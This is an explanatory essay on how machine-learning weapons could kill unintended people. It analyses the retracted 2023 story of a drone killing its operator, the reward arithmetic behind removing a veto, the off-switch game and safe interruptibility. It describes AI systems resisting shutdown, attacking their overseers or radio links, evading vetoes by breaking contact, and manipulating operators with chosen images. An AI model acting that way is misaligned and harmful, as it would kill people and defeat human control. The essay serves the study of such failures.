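# Realistic threat models for autonomous lethal action by machine learning systems

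## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and what a threat model must show

Armed forces now use weapons in which trained software selects the specific object to strike, as well as software that proposes targets for officers to approve or reject. Accounts of how such systems might go wrong range from a mislabelled truck to a drone that attacks its own crew. The question in each case is how a machine learning system could realistically kill people whom nobody meant it to kill.

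Weapons that fire without a person choosing each target are older than machine learning. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, according to Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Systems like it have mostly fired at plainly military objects in places with few civilians. Sari expects this to change because trained software can recognise more kinds of target in busier surroundings. It may already have changed in Ukraine. Investigators cited in the Hindustan Times article *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* say that a Russian drone that killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had chosen its own target.

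### Selecting and engaging

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines such systems as weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the standing American policy on the subject, similarly defines them as systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator is the person who launches, supervises or can stop the weapon, and an engagement is the use of force against one target. The ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon's directive excludes mines.

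The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how these weapons work. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflection. The weapon applies force when the readings match a "target profile", which is the set of sensor features or categories that people have set it to attack. This process does not require artificial intelligence, but it means that the user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

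The word "select" in the definition is hard to interpret. People normally choose the category of target and the machine finds the instance, so both could be said to select. Sari points out that no authoritative account settles which of the two the word covers. In practice, governments have distinguished between a category of targets and a particular group. Under the American directive, a weapon sent to attack one formation of tanks that an officer has identified is semi-autonomous, while a weapon sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, had agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the talks, the chair also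 distinguished between a category and a particular group.

The line is less clear in the field than on paper. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm searches the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group an officer chose.

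The ICRC's definition excludes two related technologies, remotely piloted weapons and decision-support software. With a remotely piloted weapon, a person steers and chooses the target from a distance. This remains true when software helps with navigation or holds a lock on a target the pilot has designated, as Russian and Ukrainian crews now routinely have it do for the last seconds of an attack. Decision-support software ranks, flags or recommends targets, and a person orders the strike. Both technologies can still do harm. An officer who accepts a wrong recommendation can kill the wrong person, just as a drone that misidentifies its target can. These arrangements are also hard to tell apart from the outside because, as the Hindustan Times notes, a drone that follows a pilot's choice of target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that chooses its own.

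### The loop, and what happens when nobody answers

Most public discussion describes the human role using a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human *in* the loop, a person selects the target before the weapon can strike it. A human *on* the loop watches a weapon that selects its own targets, and can halt it. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon completes the cycle without human involvement. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces this vocabulary through technology companies, legal scholars and White House policy on nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three phrases to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, respectively.

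The loop terms match the directive's definitions only roughly. The directive's glossary treats operator-supervised weapons as one type of autonomous weapon, so "on the loop" and "autonomous" overlap. A "fire and forget" missile counts as "in the loop" because a person picked its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch. In the revised American targeting doctrine that Bloomberg's reporters describe in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, "human in the loop" instead means that a human initiates the action, as opposed to AI initiating it while humans monitor. A defense official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the directive itself, which defines weapons that need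 no operator input after activation and sets out how to approve them. Outlook India (2026) rightly cautions that the loop terms are not universally agreed legal classifications.

A more useful distinction is whether the weapon fires when nobody gives it an order. If it does, people have only a *veto*, whereas a weapon that cannot fire until someone tells it to works by *consent*. The ICRC describes defensive guns whose users can cancel or suspend an attack, which is a veto. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can work either way. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", and it can run a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on each target. So the crew reportedly works by consent, although the drone could work under a veto or with no human check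 at all. The chair of the UN talks said that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on its capability, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, the Altius would seem to qualify however its crew runs it.

Suppose that a fraction *e* of the targets a weapon finds are wrong, that the operator recognises a wrong target with probability *d*, and that the operator's command arrives in time with probability *c*. Under a veto, a wrong target escapes only if the operator spots the error and the command gets through, so the rate of wrong strikes is *e*(1 − *cd*). Under consent, the weapon strikes a wrong target only if the operator misses the error and the command gets through, so the rate is *ec*(1 − *d*). The rate under a veto is therefore higher by *e*(1 − *c*). With a perfect link and plenty of time, *c* is 1 and the two rates are equal. If the link is jammed, *c* is 0, and the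 weapon strikes every wrong target it finds under a veto but none under consent.

This calculation assumes that operators judge equally well either way, which may not hold if approving becomes a habit. It also leaves out the legitimate targets that a jammed weapon misses while it waits for permission. Those misses are why jamming pushes armies away from requiring consent.

### Three kinds of learning system

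None of these definitions depends on how the software learned its task, but threat models do, because what a system was trained to optimise and whether it is still learning on the battlefield limit the ways it can fail.

The simplest case is a classifier, a trained model that assigns an object in sensor data to a category such as "truck". Developers show it labelled images, and for each one it outputs a probability for every category. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce a penalty. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. For a picture of a truck, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave "truck" 90 per cent, and 4.6 if it gave "truck" 1 per cent. Unless the developers add one, the penalty has no term for people standing next to the truck, and it is no higher for mistaking a bus for a tank than for mistaking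 a truck for one. The Hindustan Times describes a military example, a classifier in Russian drones that recognises a single class of object and runs on a consumer circuit board. Learning normally ends before deployment, so the drone carries a fixed copy of the model. If that copy mistakes a certain kind of roof for a vehicle, it will keep doing so until somebody trains and loads a new version.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. It produces a policy, the learned rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. The standard military example is simulated air combat, in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged a contest between AI pilots in 2020. At each step the agent manoeuvres, the simulator works out the result, and a formula written by the developers returns a number, perhaps positive for getting behind the opponent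 and negative for hitting the ground. Training raises the expected total of these numbers, usually with later ones discounted: *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, with γ a little below 1. Because the total includes later rewards, a policy can learn to give up reward now for a larger gain later, which a classifier trained one image at a time does not learn to do.

Nearly all of this learning takes place in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and engineers normally freeze the policy before it flies a real aircraft. The reward shaped the policy's behaviour during training, but a frozen policy no longer receives it, and its formula need not be on the aircraft. Learning in the field is possible, but American policy discourages it. The Congressional Research Service notes that a change in a weapon's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require the weapon to be tested again.

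A language-model agent is a large language model that pursues a task by calling tools or controlling a machine. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, with the same kind of penalty as a classifier. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to give answers that people rate highly and to complete tasks whose results a computer can check. In use, an ordinary program gives the model a text containing its instructions, carries out whatever action the model's output requests, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The weights usually stay fixed throughout, but anything in the text can affect the next output, so the agent can change its behaviour in the middle of a task without retraining. It also receives its goal in ordinary words at the time of use, whereas the other two systems get theirs from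 training.

According to NDTV, the Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it was building a network of AI agents for commanders and that human judgment would remain "at the center of every targeting decision". Such a network would be decision support. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* states that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) in an autonomous weapon.

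### Four questions for any story of harm

A threat model describes how harm comes about in enough detail that someone can check it against a real system. It must identify what fails or attacks, what abilities this requires, the steps that lead to harm, and what would stop them.

Puscas's *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, offers a workable division of failures into three groups. Some come from the technology itself and are unintended. Others are deliberate attacks on how a system learns or acts. The third group arises between people and machines, for instance when operators trust an output too readily. The Pentagon's own list of causes of failure covers similar ground, from coding errors and lost communications to jamming, decoys and human error. A case is harder to classify when a crew approves a shot at a friendly aircraft, believing it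 to be an enemy missile, because the crew meant to fire but did not mean to kill the person it killed. Such an error still belongs on the list, even though it passed through a human decision.

The brigade's drone swarm shows how the questions fit together. It can strike the wrong target without being attacked, because the scouts' information has aged and the profile "tank" is broader than the formation the officer had in mind. The drones need only fly a search pattern and match shapes. Only a few steps are needed as well. The tanks scatter, the swarm searches, the classifier returns "tank" for a tracked farm vehicle or one of the brigade's own tanks, and a drone dives. A tight limit on area and time might prevent this. Requiring an operator's consent before each dive might too, if the operator can distinguish those vehicles from enemy tanks on a screen. If the enemy puts out decoys, the answer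 to the first question changes, and the answer to the second, about abilities, must include what the enemy has to know about the target profile.

Now suppose a drone attacks the brigade's command post to prevent anyone from recalling it. The hardware and the deaths are the same, but the second answer is much longer. The software would have to represent the command post as the source of the recall order, predict that a recall would lower whatever it was optimising, and then plan and carry out an attack on a target outside its profile. Whether this is realistic depends on whether anyone has shown all these abilities together in the kind of system the drone carries, and a classifier that matches shapes has none of them.

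## The 2023 story of a drone that kills its operator

The best-known account of a drone that attacks its own side to avoid being stopped comes from a talk at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The speaker, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, was the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He had worked on a system that takes control of an F-16 to keep it from hitting the ground, and he was involved in testing F-16s that software can fly in a dogfight.

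*Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the society's own account of the event, by Robinson and Bridgewater, reported Hamilton's warning that AI is easy to deceive and finds unexpected ways to reach its goal. As an example, he described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the "final go/no go". The drone earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it to hold fire. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone began destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

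### How the story spread and what Hamilton withdrew

Vice News ran the story on the evening of 1 June, and its article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to Channel 4's fact-check *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, which takes its title from Vice's headline. Insider and Fox News published similar pieces. All three headlines mentioned a simulation, but some people dropped that detail in retelling the story. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes a tweet, shared hundreds of times, that mentions the simulation only in an attached screenshot.

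On 2 June the society added a correction. Hamilton told it he "mis-spoke", and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, said the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton still said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the scenario was a "plausible outcome".

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* pointed out that press officers at Air Force headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at Hamilton's base in Florida, so the denial does not completely rule one out. But Hamilton was the only source for the simulation, and after he retracted the claim, no evidence remained that anyone had run it. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*,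 rated the claim false for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Full Fact could not establish who had devised the thought experiment.

The story continued to circulate after it was corrected. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* carries an update from 2 June, but its headline still presents the killing as something the Air Force reported. *You Are the Mouse Now*, a 2026 Substack post by gcoleman86, mentions the correction but still treats the story as proof of how AI works, on the ground that nobody had disputed the drone's behaviour. That is wrong, since the defence and AI specialists a BBC reporter consulted for *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* were all very sceptical.

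### Why removing the operator can pay

The story's logic is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose there are five missile sites worth 10 points each, and each strike goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it. The operator vetoes two strikes, perhaps because civilians live beside those launchers. A policy that obeys destroys three sites and earns 30 points. A policy that attacks the operator first uses up the time and the missile it needed for one site, then destroys the other four and earns 40. It loses no points for killing the operator and avoids the 20-point loss from the vetoes. Reinforcement learning pushes the total upwards, so it favours the attack, although the calculation involves no hostility or wish to survive.

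The comparison works for any number of sites *n*, each worth *v* points, and any veto rate *q*. Obeying scores (1 − *q*)*nv* on average, while removing the operator scores (*n* − 1)*v*. Removal therefore scores higher when *q* > 1/*n*, that is, when the expected number of vetoes in a mission exceeds one. The threshold is a veto rate of 20 per cent with five sites and 5 per cent with 20. With a single site, removal never scores higher. The value of a site cancels out, so making each target worth less would not change the threshold. The incentive is stronger for a drone that can strike many targets in one flight than for a missile that can strike one.

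The attack also does not have to be certain to succeed. If it fails, four sites remain under a working veto, and these yield 24 points on average. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the expected total is 24 + 16*p*, which is more than obedience yields when *p* is above 0.375. However, the policy has to learn from delayed rewards, because attacking the operator earns no points immediately.

If the developers add a penalty of 15 points for killing the operator, that act yields 25 points, less than the 30 for obeying, and training no longer favours it. (Any penalty above 10 would be enough.) But destroying the radio tower still means giving up one site and still yields 40, because the penalty covers only one way of silencing the operator and the policy still gains from doing so. If the developers penalised attacks on the tower as well, the policy might learn to fly behind a ridge where the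 radio does not reach. If the detour took no extra time, the policy would earn the full 50 points, more than from either attack.

That last case suggests that the story's violent ending is less likely than it first appears. If a policy can escape the veto without using a missile, training will favour that over an attack that uses one. An engineer worried about this should first look for drones that lose contact when a veto is likely, and then for drones that attack their crews. The underlying fault is that the reward puts no value on remaining under control. Mathematical work on the off-switch game and safe interruptibility addresses this problem directly.

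Another fix is to award points only for strikes that the operator has explicitly approved. Killing the operator or destroying the radio tower then earns nothing, because either one prevents approval. This works only if the scoring program checks that an approval actually arrived. If it treats the absence of a veto as approval, both attacks are worth 40 points again.

Rewarding approval still gives the policy a reason to influence the operator. Suppose the policy also chooses which camera images the operator sees. It could turn a veto into an approval by choosing images that leave out the houses beside a launcher. If this worked for both vetoed sites, the total would rise from 30 to 50. The same tactic would also increase the total under the original reward. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a related scenario, in which a surveillance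 system reports enemies who are not there so that nobody shuts it down for poor performance. The scenario is an illustration, and the paper reports no test of it. The obvious defence is to give the operator a source of information that the policy does not control.

### What has to be true for the story to happen

The arithmetic shows that the attack can pay under certain assumptions. Four conditions have to hold together before a system would carry it out:

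1. The operator, or the equipment that carries the operator's orders, is represented in the agent's observations.
2. Attacking that person or equipment is an action available to the agent.
3. Training has shown that the attack raises the reward, or the agent has a model that predicts it.
4. Stopping works by veto: an order can prevent a strike, but silence permits it.

A drone's software for hunting missile sites might receive radar signals, camera images and a map. The operator's decision could reach it as a single bit of data that doesn't reveal where the operator is. A simulated drone can kill a simulated operator only if a programmer has given the operator a location, made that location destructible, and written a rule that stops the vetoes when it is destroyed. A simulator meant to teach attacks on missile sites has little need for any of this, since a random number generator could supply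 the vetoes. This is one reason to take seriously a suggestion from social media, reported by the BBC, that any such experiment was more likely a planned scenario than one in which a machine learned as it went.

If the simulator did include a destructible operator, the agent would only have to learn that missions go better after a missile hits a certain kind of building. It would not need the concept of a person or an order. The behaviour would be harder to transfer to a real war, because the real building would have to appear in the drone's sensor data and look enough like the simulated one. An operator hundreds of kilometres away would not appear in that data.

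The available actions depend on how much of the aircraft the policy controls. If it can only choose from a list of detected enemy radars, it cannot target the operator, however badly the reward is written. If it steers the aircraft and can release weapons at any coordinates, it can attack the operator. The War Zone asked why the designers in Hamilton's story only deducted points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible, for example with a geofence, a software boundary that the drone cannot cross or fire beyond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an omission in an objective is dangerous only in combination with particular tasks, surroundings and available actions.

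An attack on the radio tower is more believable than one on the operator. *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, a Forever Wars newsletter piece (June 2023), observes that disrupting enemy signals is ordinary preparation for bombing air defences. A drone built for that mission might therefore have communication equipment among its legitimate targets, and its error would be attacking its own side's equipment. However, in 2022 former Air Force secretary Deborah Lee James doubted that the service would let an autonomous system switch targets on its own if people would die as a result, according to Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). That restriction would be a matter of policy, which is a weaker barrier than a technical limit.

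Next, the agent has to learn that the attack increases its reward. Suppose that early in training, when its behaviour is nearly random, the agent destroys the operator's post in one mission out of 10,000. A million simulated missions would then contain about 100 examples, which might be enough for the agent to learn from. If the post lies outside the area where the simulated drone flies, there may be no examples.

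When an agent discovers the behaviour in simulation, the engineers also have a chance to notice it, and in Hamilton's telling they did and changed the scoring. For a real death to occur, they would have to miss the behaviour, freeze the policy that contains it, and load that policy onto an armed aircraft. An agent that plans with a general model of the world could skip the trial and error, because it could predict that killing the operator would stop the vetoes, but an image classifier can neither learn the behaviour by trial and error nor plan it.

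The veto condition is the easiest to overlook. It has two parts, and the policy has a reason to attack the operator only if both hold. First, something outside the policy must enforce the operator's "no". If the policy could fire despite a "no" and still collect its points, it would do so and earn 50, with no reason to attack the operator. Second, the same mechanism must let the drone fire when it receives no message, because otherwise removing the operator would not free it to fire.

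Hamilton's account is inconsistent about whether the drone needs the operator's approval to fire or can fire unless the operator vetoes it. He mentions a human's "final go/no go" and an operator who "would say yes", which imply that the drone needs approval. Killing the operator would then end the mission with no further points. Elsewhere he describes an operator who sometimes tells the drone to hold fire, which fits either arrangement, but the ending makes sense only under a veto. The War Zone noticed the inconsistency and asked whether the software was supposed to be able to rewrite its own parameters. But if the software could remove the approval requirement, it would still have no need to kill the operator.

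### A lock that the policy cannot open

In the BBC's report, Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, said that aircraft designers always add a second computer, programmed by older methods, which can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange. Because the second computer does not learn, no reward can train it to cooperate with the first.

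As Wright describes it, this computer still acts as a veto. It has to recognise strange behaviour before it can intervene, and a drone that drifts behind a ridge may not look strange. A consent lock only has to keep the weapon inert until it receives a valid approval for a particular target, without judging whether the policy is behaving well. Suppose the designers add such a lock but keep the original faulty reward of 10 points for every site destroyed. Obeying still earns 30 points, while killing the operator or destroying the tower earns nothing, because the lock never opens again. The drone also could not fire the first missile at the operator without the operator's approval.

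Let *c* be the share of sites for which the radio link works. Under a veto the expected score is 50 − 20*c*, so losing contact raises it. Under consent the expected score is 30*c*, so losing contact lowers it. A policy trained with the lock in the simulator would therefore learn to keep its radio working. A policy trained without the lock might still turn towards the operator's post after engineers fitted one, because a frozen policy does not adjust to new incentives. The lock would still prevent the shot. Its main advantage over a better reward is that it protects the operator even when nobody has foreseen what the policy learned.

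However, a lock on the missiles does not stop the aircraft from crashing into a building, so the flight controls need a separate boundary. The lock also fails if the policy can send it a forged approval. Misleading images are as effective as before at getting an operator's approval, because the lock can verify the approval but not the reason for it. If communications are completely jammed, no approval can reach the drone, so it destroys none of the three sites that the operator would have approved.

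### How much the story is worth as evidence

Forever Wars argued that the Air Force's denial missed the point, calling the requirement for human approval "window dressing" if a weapon can get rid of the person who gives it. This is a good argument against relying on a veto, since removing the human leaves the weapon free to fire, but it fails against a consent lock, which stops the weapon from firing without the human. The newsletter's comparison to self-driving cars that brake while changing lanes is more persuasive, because a system can kill someone by pursuing a badly chosen objective in an ordinary, clumsy way.

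Colijn and Podar raised a similar worry about the draft text that governments were negotiating at the United Nations. They criticise its assumption that human operators can always intervene, and warn of a "stop button problem", in which a system resists shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its mission. In their example, commanders try to recall an autonomous unit after a crisis has eased, but the unit has orders to "defend at all costs", so it disregards the recall and keeps operating. This is more realistic than Hamilton's version in one respect, since the unit does not have to locate or attack anyone. It only requires a design in which the learned software processes the recall as just another input. If the recall cut power to the weapons through a separate circuit, the software's objective would not matter. Like Hamilton, Colijn and Podar argue from a scenario and do not show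 a system that behaves this way.

Hamilton was therefore partly right that nobody needed to run the experiment. The scoring alone shows that a reward for destroying targets, combined with a binding veto and nothing else, favours getting rid of the veto. It also shows why penalising one bad act tends to shift the problem to another, as has happened with learning agents in games and simulators. But someone has to inspect or test a particular drone to find out whether it can observe its operator, attack the operator and learn that the attack raises its score.

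Most of the systems that armed forces were building in 2023 did not fit the story. For the F-16 tests that Hamilton's base was preparing to support, Navy Times describes a plan in which human pilots would take off, fly to the test area and then hand control to the software. Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, which looked back at the episode later that year, found American military AI at work on tasks such as flagging changes in satellite images for a person to check. It quotes Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, who called these systems "brittle and unreliable". Unreliability is a different problem from the one in Hamilton's story, where the drone is too effective at its task.

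More recent weapons are closer to full autonomy, but they don't behave like the drone in the story. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens with the complaint that debates about future catastrophe obscure the people whom AI weapons are killing now. In July 2026, for example, a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found no antenna in its wreckage, according to *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), so unlike the drone in the story, it had no operator's veto to escape once it was in the air.

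## Mathematical models of an agent and its off switch

The drone in Hamilton's story got no reward for staying under human control. Researchers have studied that fault in small mathematical models, asking when an agent that maximises reward will let a person stop it. They have proposed making the agent uncertain about what people want, choosing a learning rule that ignores interruptions, and letting an interrupted agent go on earning reward in a simulation.

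### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot considering a single action and a human who can press its off switch. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the switch; turn itself off; or announce the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or turn it off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and being off is worth 0. The robot receives the same payoff as the human but has only a probability distribution over *U*.

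Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows *U* and never errs allows the action only when *U* is +10, so waiting yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Waiting is best because the human's decision is based on information that the robot lacks.

If the human makes no mistakes, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is the expected gain from good actions or the expected loss from bad ones, whichever is smaller. Here these are 6 and 8, so the advantage is 6. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, even if it is nearly sure that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected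 value of a choice. But the result holds only if the human's decision depends on *U*. If lightning pressed the button half the time, waiting would have an expected value of −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

People make mistakes, so suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Waiting then yields 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 6 − 14*e*, which is better than switching off only if *e* is below about 0.43. The original paper instead assumes that the human errs less often when more is at stake.

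A robot that is certain of its objective has no use for the human's information. If it assigns probability 1 to *U* = 10, acting yields 10 and waiting yields 10(1 − *e*). The robot therefore gains 10*e* by disabling the switch, which is positive whenever the human can err. People would sometimes want the switch disabled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. A harmless goal doesn't remove the incentive to avoid being switched off. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, points out that an agent with a fixed goal of human welfare would have no reason to kill the people who can stop it, but could still gain by making them less likely to do so.

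Near-certainty has almost the same effect. If the robot gives the good outcome a probability of 0.95, acting yields 8.5 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 10 per cent of the time. At 0.99 the limit falls to 2 per cent. Designers have to match the robot's uncertainty to how much it doesn't know, because a robot made as uncertain as possible would choose badly and produce little of value.

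### What the game leaves out

The human's answer may be garbled on its way to the agent. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers a software assistant deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once yields 40 on average, and asking first yields 40.5. Because the difference is so small, the assistant would do better not to ask if a noisy channel swapped "yes" and "no" more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. Neth also objects that the theorem about free information assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, and agents that give extra weight to the worst case can have good reason to avoid information.

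The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has a program that deletes files. The user knows whether her computer is old or new, while the assistant knows which kind the program was written for. A matching program is worth 3 on the old computer and 5 on the new one. A new program crashes the old computer (−5), and an old program fails harmlessly on the new one (−1). All four combinations are equally likely.

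If the assistant always asks, the user's best answer is "no" on the old computer and "yes" on the new one, which yields 1 on average. If it runs old programs without asking and asks only about new ones, the average rises to 1.75. So the best policy sometimes acts without asking the human, even when the human is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's goal. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information made the assistant defer less. A drone and its operator also have different information, since the drone has the latest sensor data and the operator may know that friendly troops have moved into the area.

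A more basic objection is that the robot's model of human preferences could contain a bug. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a system a 10 per cent chance of a sign error in its reward formula. In half of those cases the system ignores the stop order and does damage worth −50, because its formula counts the damage as a gain. The average loss from this is 2.5, and the human can never gain more than 2, so no set of orders gives her a positive expected result. When Carey hard-codes the system to obey the stop order, the human can get an expected result of 0.9. But if the system can take a route that avoids the states in which the button works, the expected result is negative again.

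In 2017, Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the agent first follows orders for a while and then checks whether its model predicts them. Carey argues that such an agent would still resist correction of any error the check doesn't cover. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small, verified stopping module rather than on a flawless model of everything people value. The consent lock described earlier follows the same principle.

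Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about agents that can reason about requests. An urgent order to stop is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, so an agent that cares about human preferences will often do better by stopping. Thorstad argues that Elliott Thornley's theorem, which predicts that many agents will prevent their own shutdown, describes agents that nobody has yet asked to stop. Thorstad's reply is a good one for an agent whose objective includes what people want, but a reward based only on the number of missile sites destroyed gives no weight to an operator's wishes.

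A weapon with a frozen policy does this reasoning only if its engineers build it in. They could use the game's arithmetic as a fixed rule for when a drone should consult its operator, with no learning in flight, by assigning values to right and wrong strikes and taking the probabilities from the classifier. However, a classifier can give a 99 per cent probability that an object is a truck without estimating whether the operator wants that truck destroyed. An overconfident classifier would also make the drone consult its operator too rarely.

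The game also assumes that the human always answers. Suppose a drone is 95 per cent confident, its operator never errs, and the radio link works with probability *c*. If the drone may not strike without a reply, waiting yields 9.5*c*. When *c* is below about 0.89, this is less than the 8.5 that acting immediately yields. Jamming therefore gives a confident agent a reason to bypass a consent lock, so the lock must be out of the policy's reach. If the drone may strike when it gets no reply, waiting never yields less than acting, so the agent has no reason to disable the veto, even though jamming makes the veto useless.

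### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, keeps the agent's objective fixed and examines what the agent learns from being stopped. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If each trip outside earns at most one reward, the average reward per trip falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but intervening changed its task.

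"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) models the off switch as a button that replaces the agent's own policy with an interruption policy, such as "stop moving". A press takes effect with probability θ, which rises towards 1 over time. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, designers can choose a schedule for θ under which the agent's own policy still becomes optimal for a world without interruptions. Such an agent eventually acts as if nobody will stop it again, however often people have stopped it before.

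Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, has this property under certain conditions. It keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, which brings a reward *r* and a new state *s*′, it moves the estimate towards *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′). The maximum is over the actions available in the new state, so it stays the same if an operator forces the agent to take a worse one. A related method, Sarsa, instead uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Forced actions therefore lower its estimates for states where people tend to intervene, and it learns to avoid those states.

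Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the problem with a choice between two places. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying in the first earns 0.9 a step, for a total value of 1.8, and moving to the second earns 1 a step, for a total of 2. If an operator interrupts the agent in the second place at least half the time, the value of going there drops to 1.75 or less. Sarsa then learns to stay, while Q-learning still learns to move. The repair is to have Sarsa update its estimate, when an interruption occurs, with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

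The proof requires a finite set of states that can all be reached from one another, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. Constant interruption would prevent this exploration, so the button must sometimes fail during learning. One permitted schedule sets θ, the probability that a button press takes effect, to 1 − 1/log *t* after *t* steps. After a million steps, about 7 per cent of presses would have no effect. That failure rate is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a live firing range. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) note in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that such slow schedules guard against an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may work in practice.

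In the earlier example of five missile sites, a Q-learner that treated vetoes as forced actions would value obedience at 50 points, as if no veto were coming. It would still lose one site by attacking the operator, so it would have no reason to attack. This protection is narrow because Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct for the task. A drone with a bad reward would resume its bad behaviour as soon as the interruption ended. MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), an announcement by the research institute where Armstrong was an associate, describes interruptibility as part of the larger problem of building agents that accept correction.

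Ending a mission also differs from interrupting it. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that if rewards are never negative, an idealised agent that knows its environment avoids actions certain to terminate it. If rewards are always negative, it seeks those actions. The agent values termination at zero, so subtracting a constant from every reward can reverse its behaviour. A drone that loses a point for every second in the air might learn to crash early.

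Orseau and Armstrong describe an easy case that applies to a weapon that stops learning before launch. Developers train the agent to the optimal policy first and add the override afterwards, so the frozen policy can't learn to avoid interruptions in service. If the training included vetoes, however, the choice of learning method matters. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover tables of values, not the neural networks that most modern agents use. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to policy search, a family of methods that adjust the policy directly and are common in robot control.

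### Several agents at once

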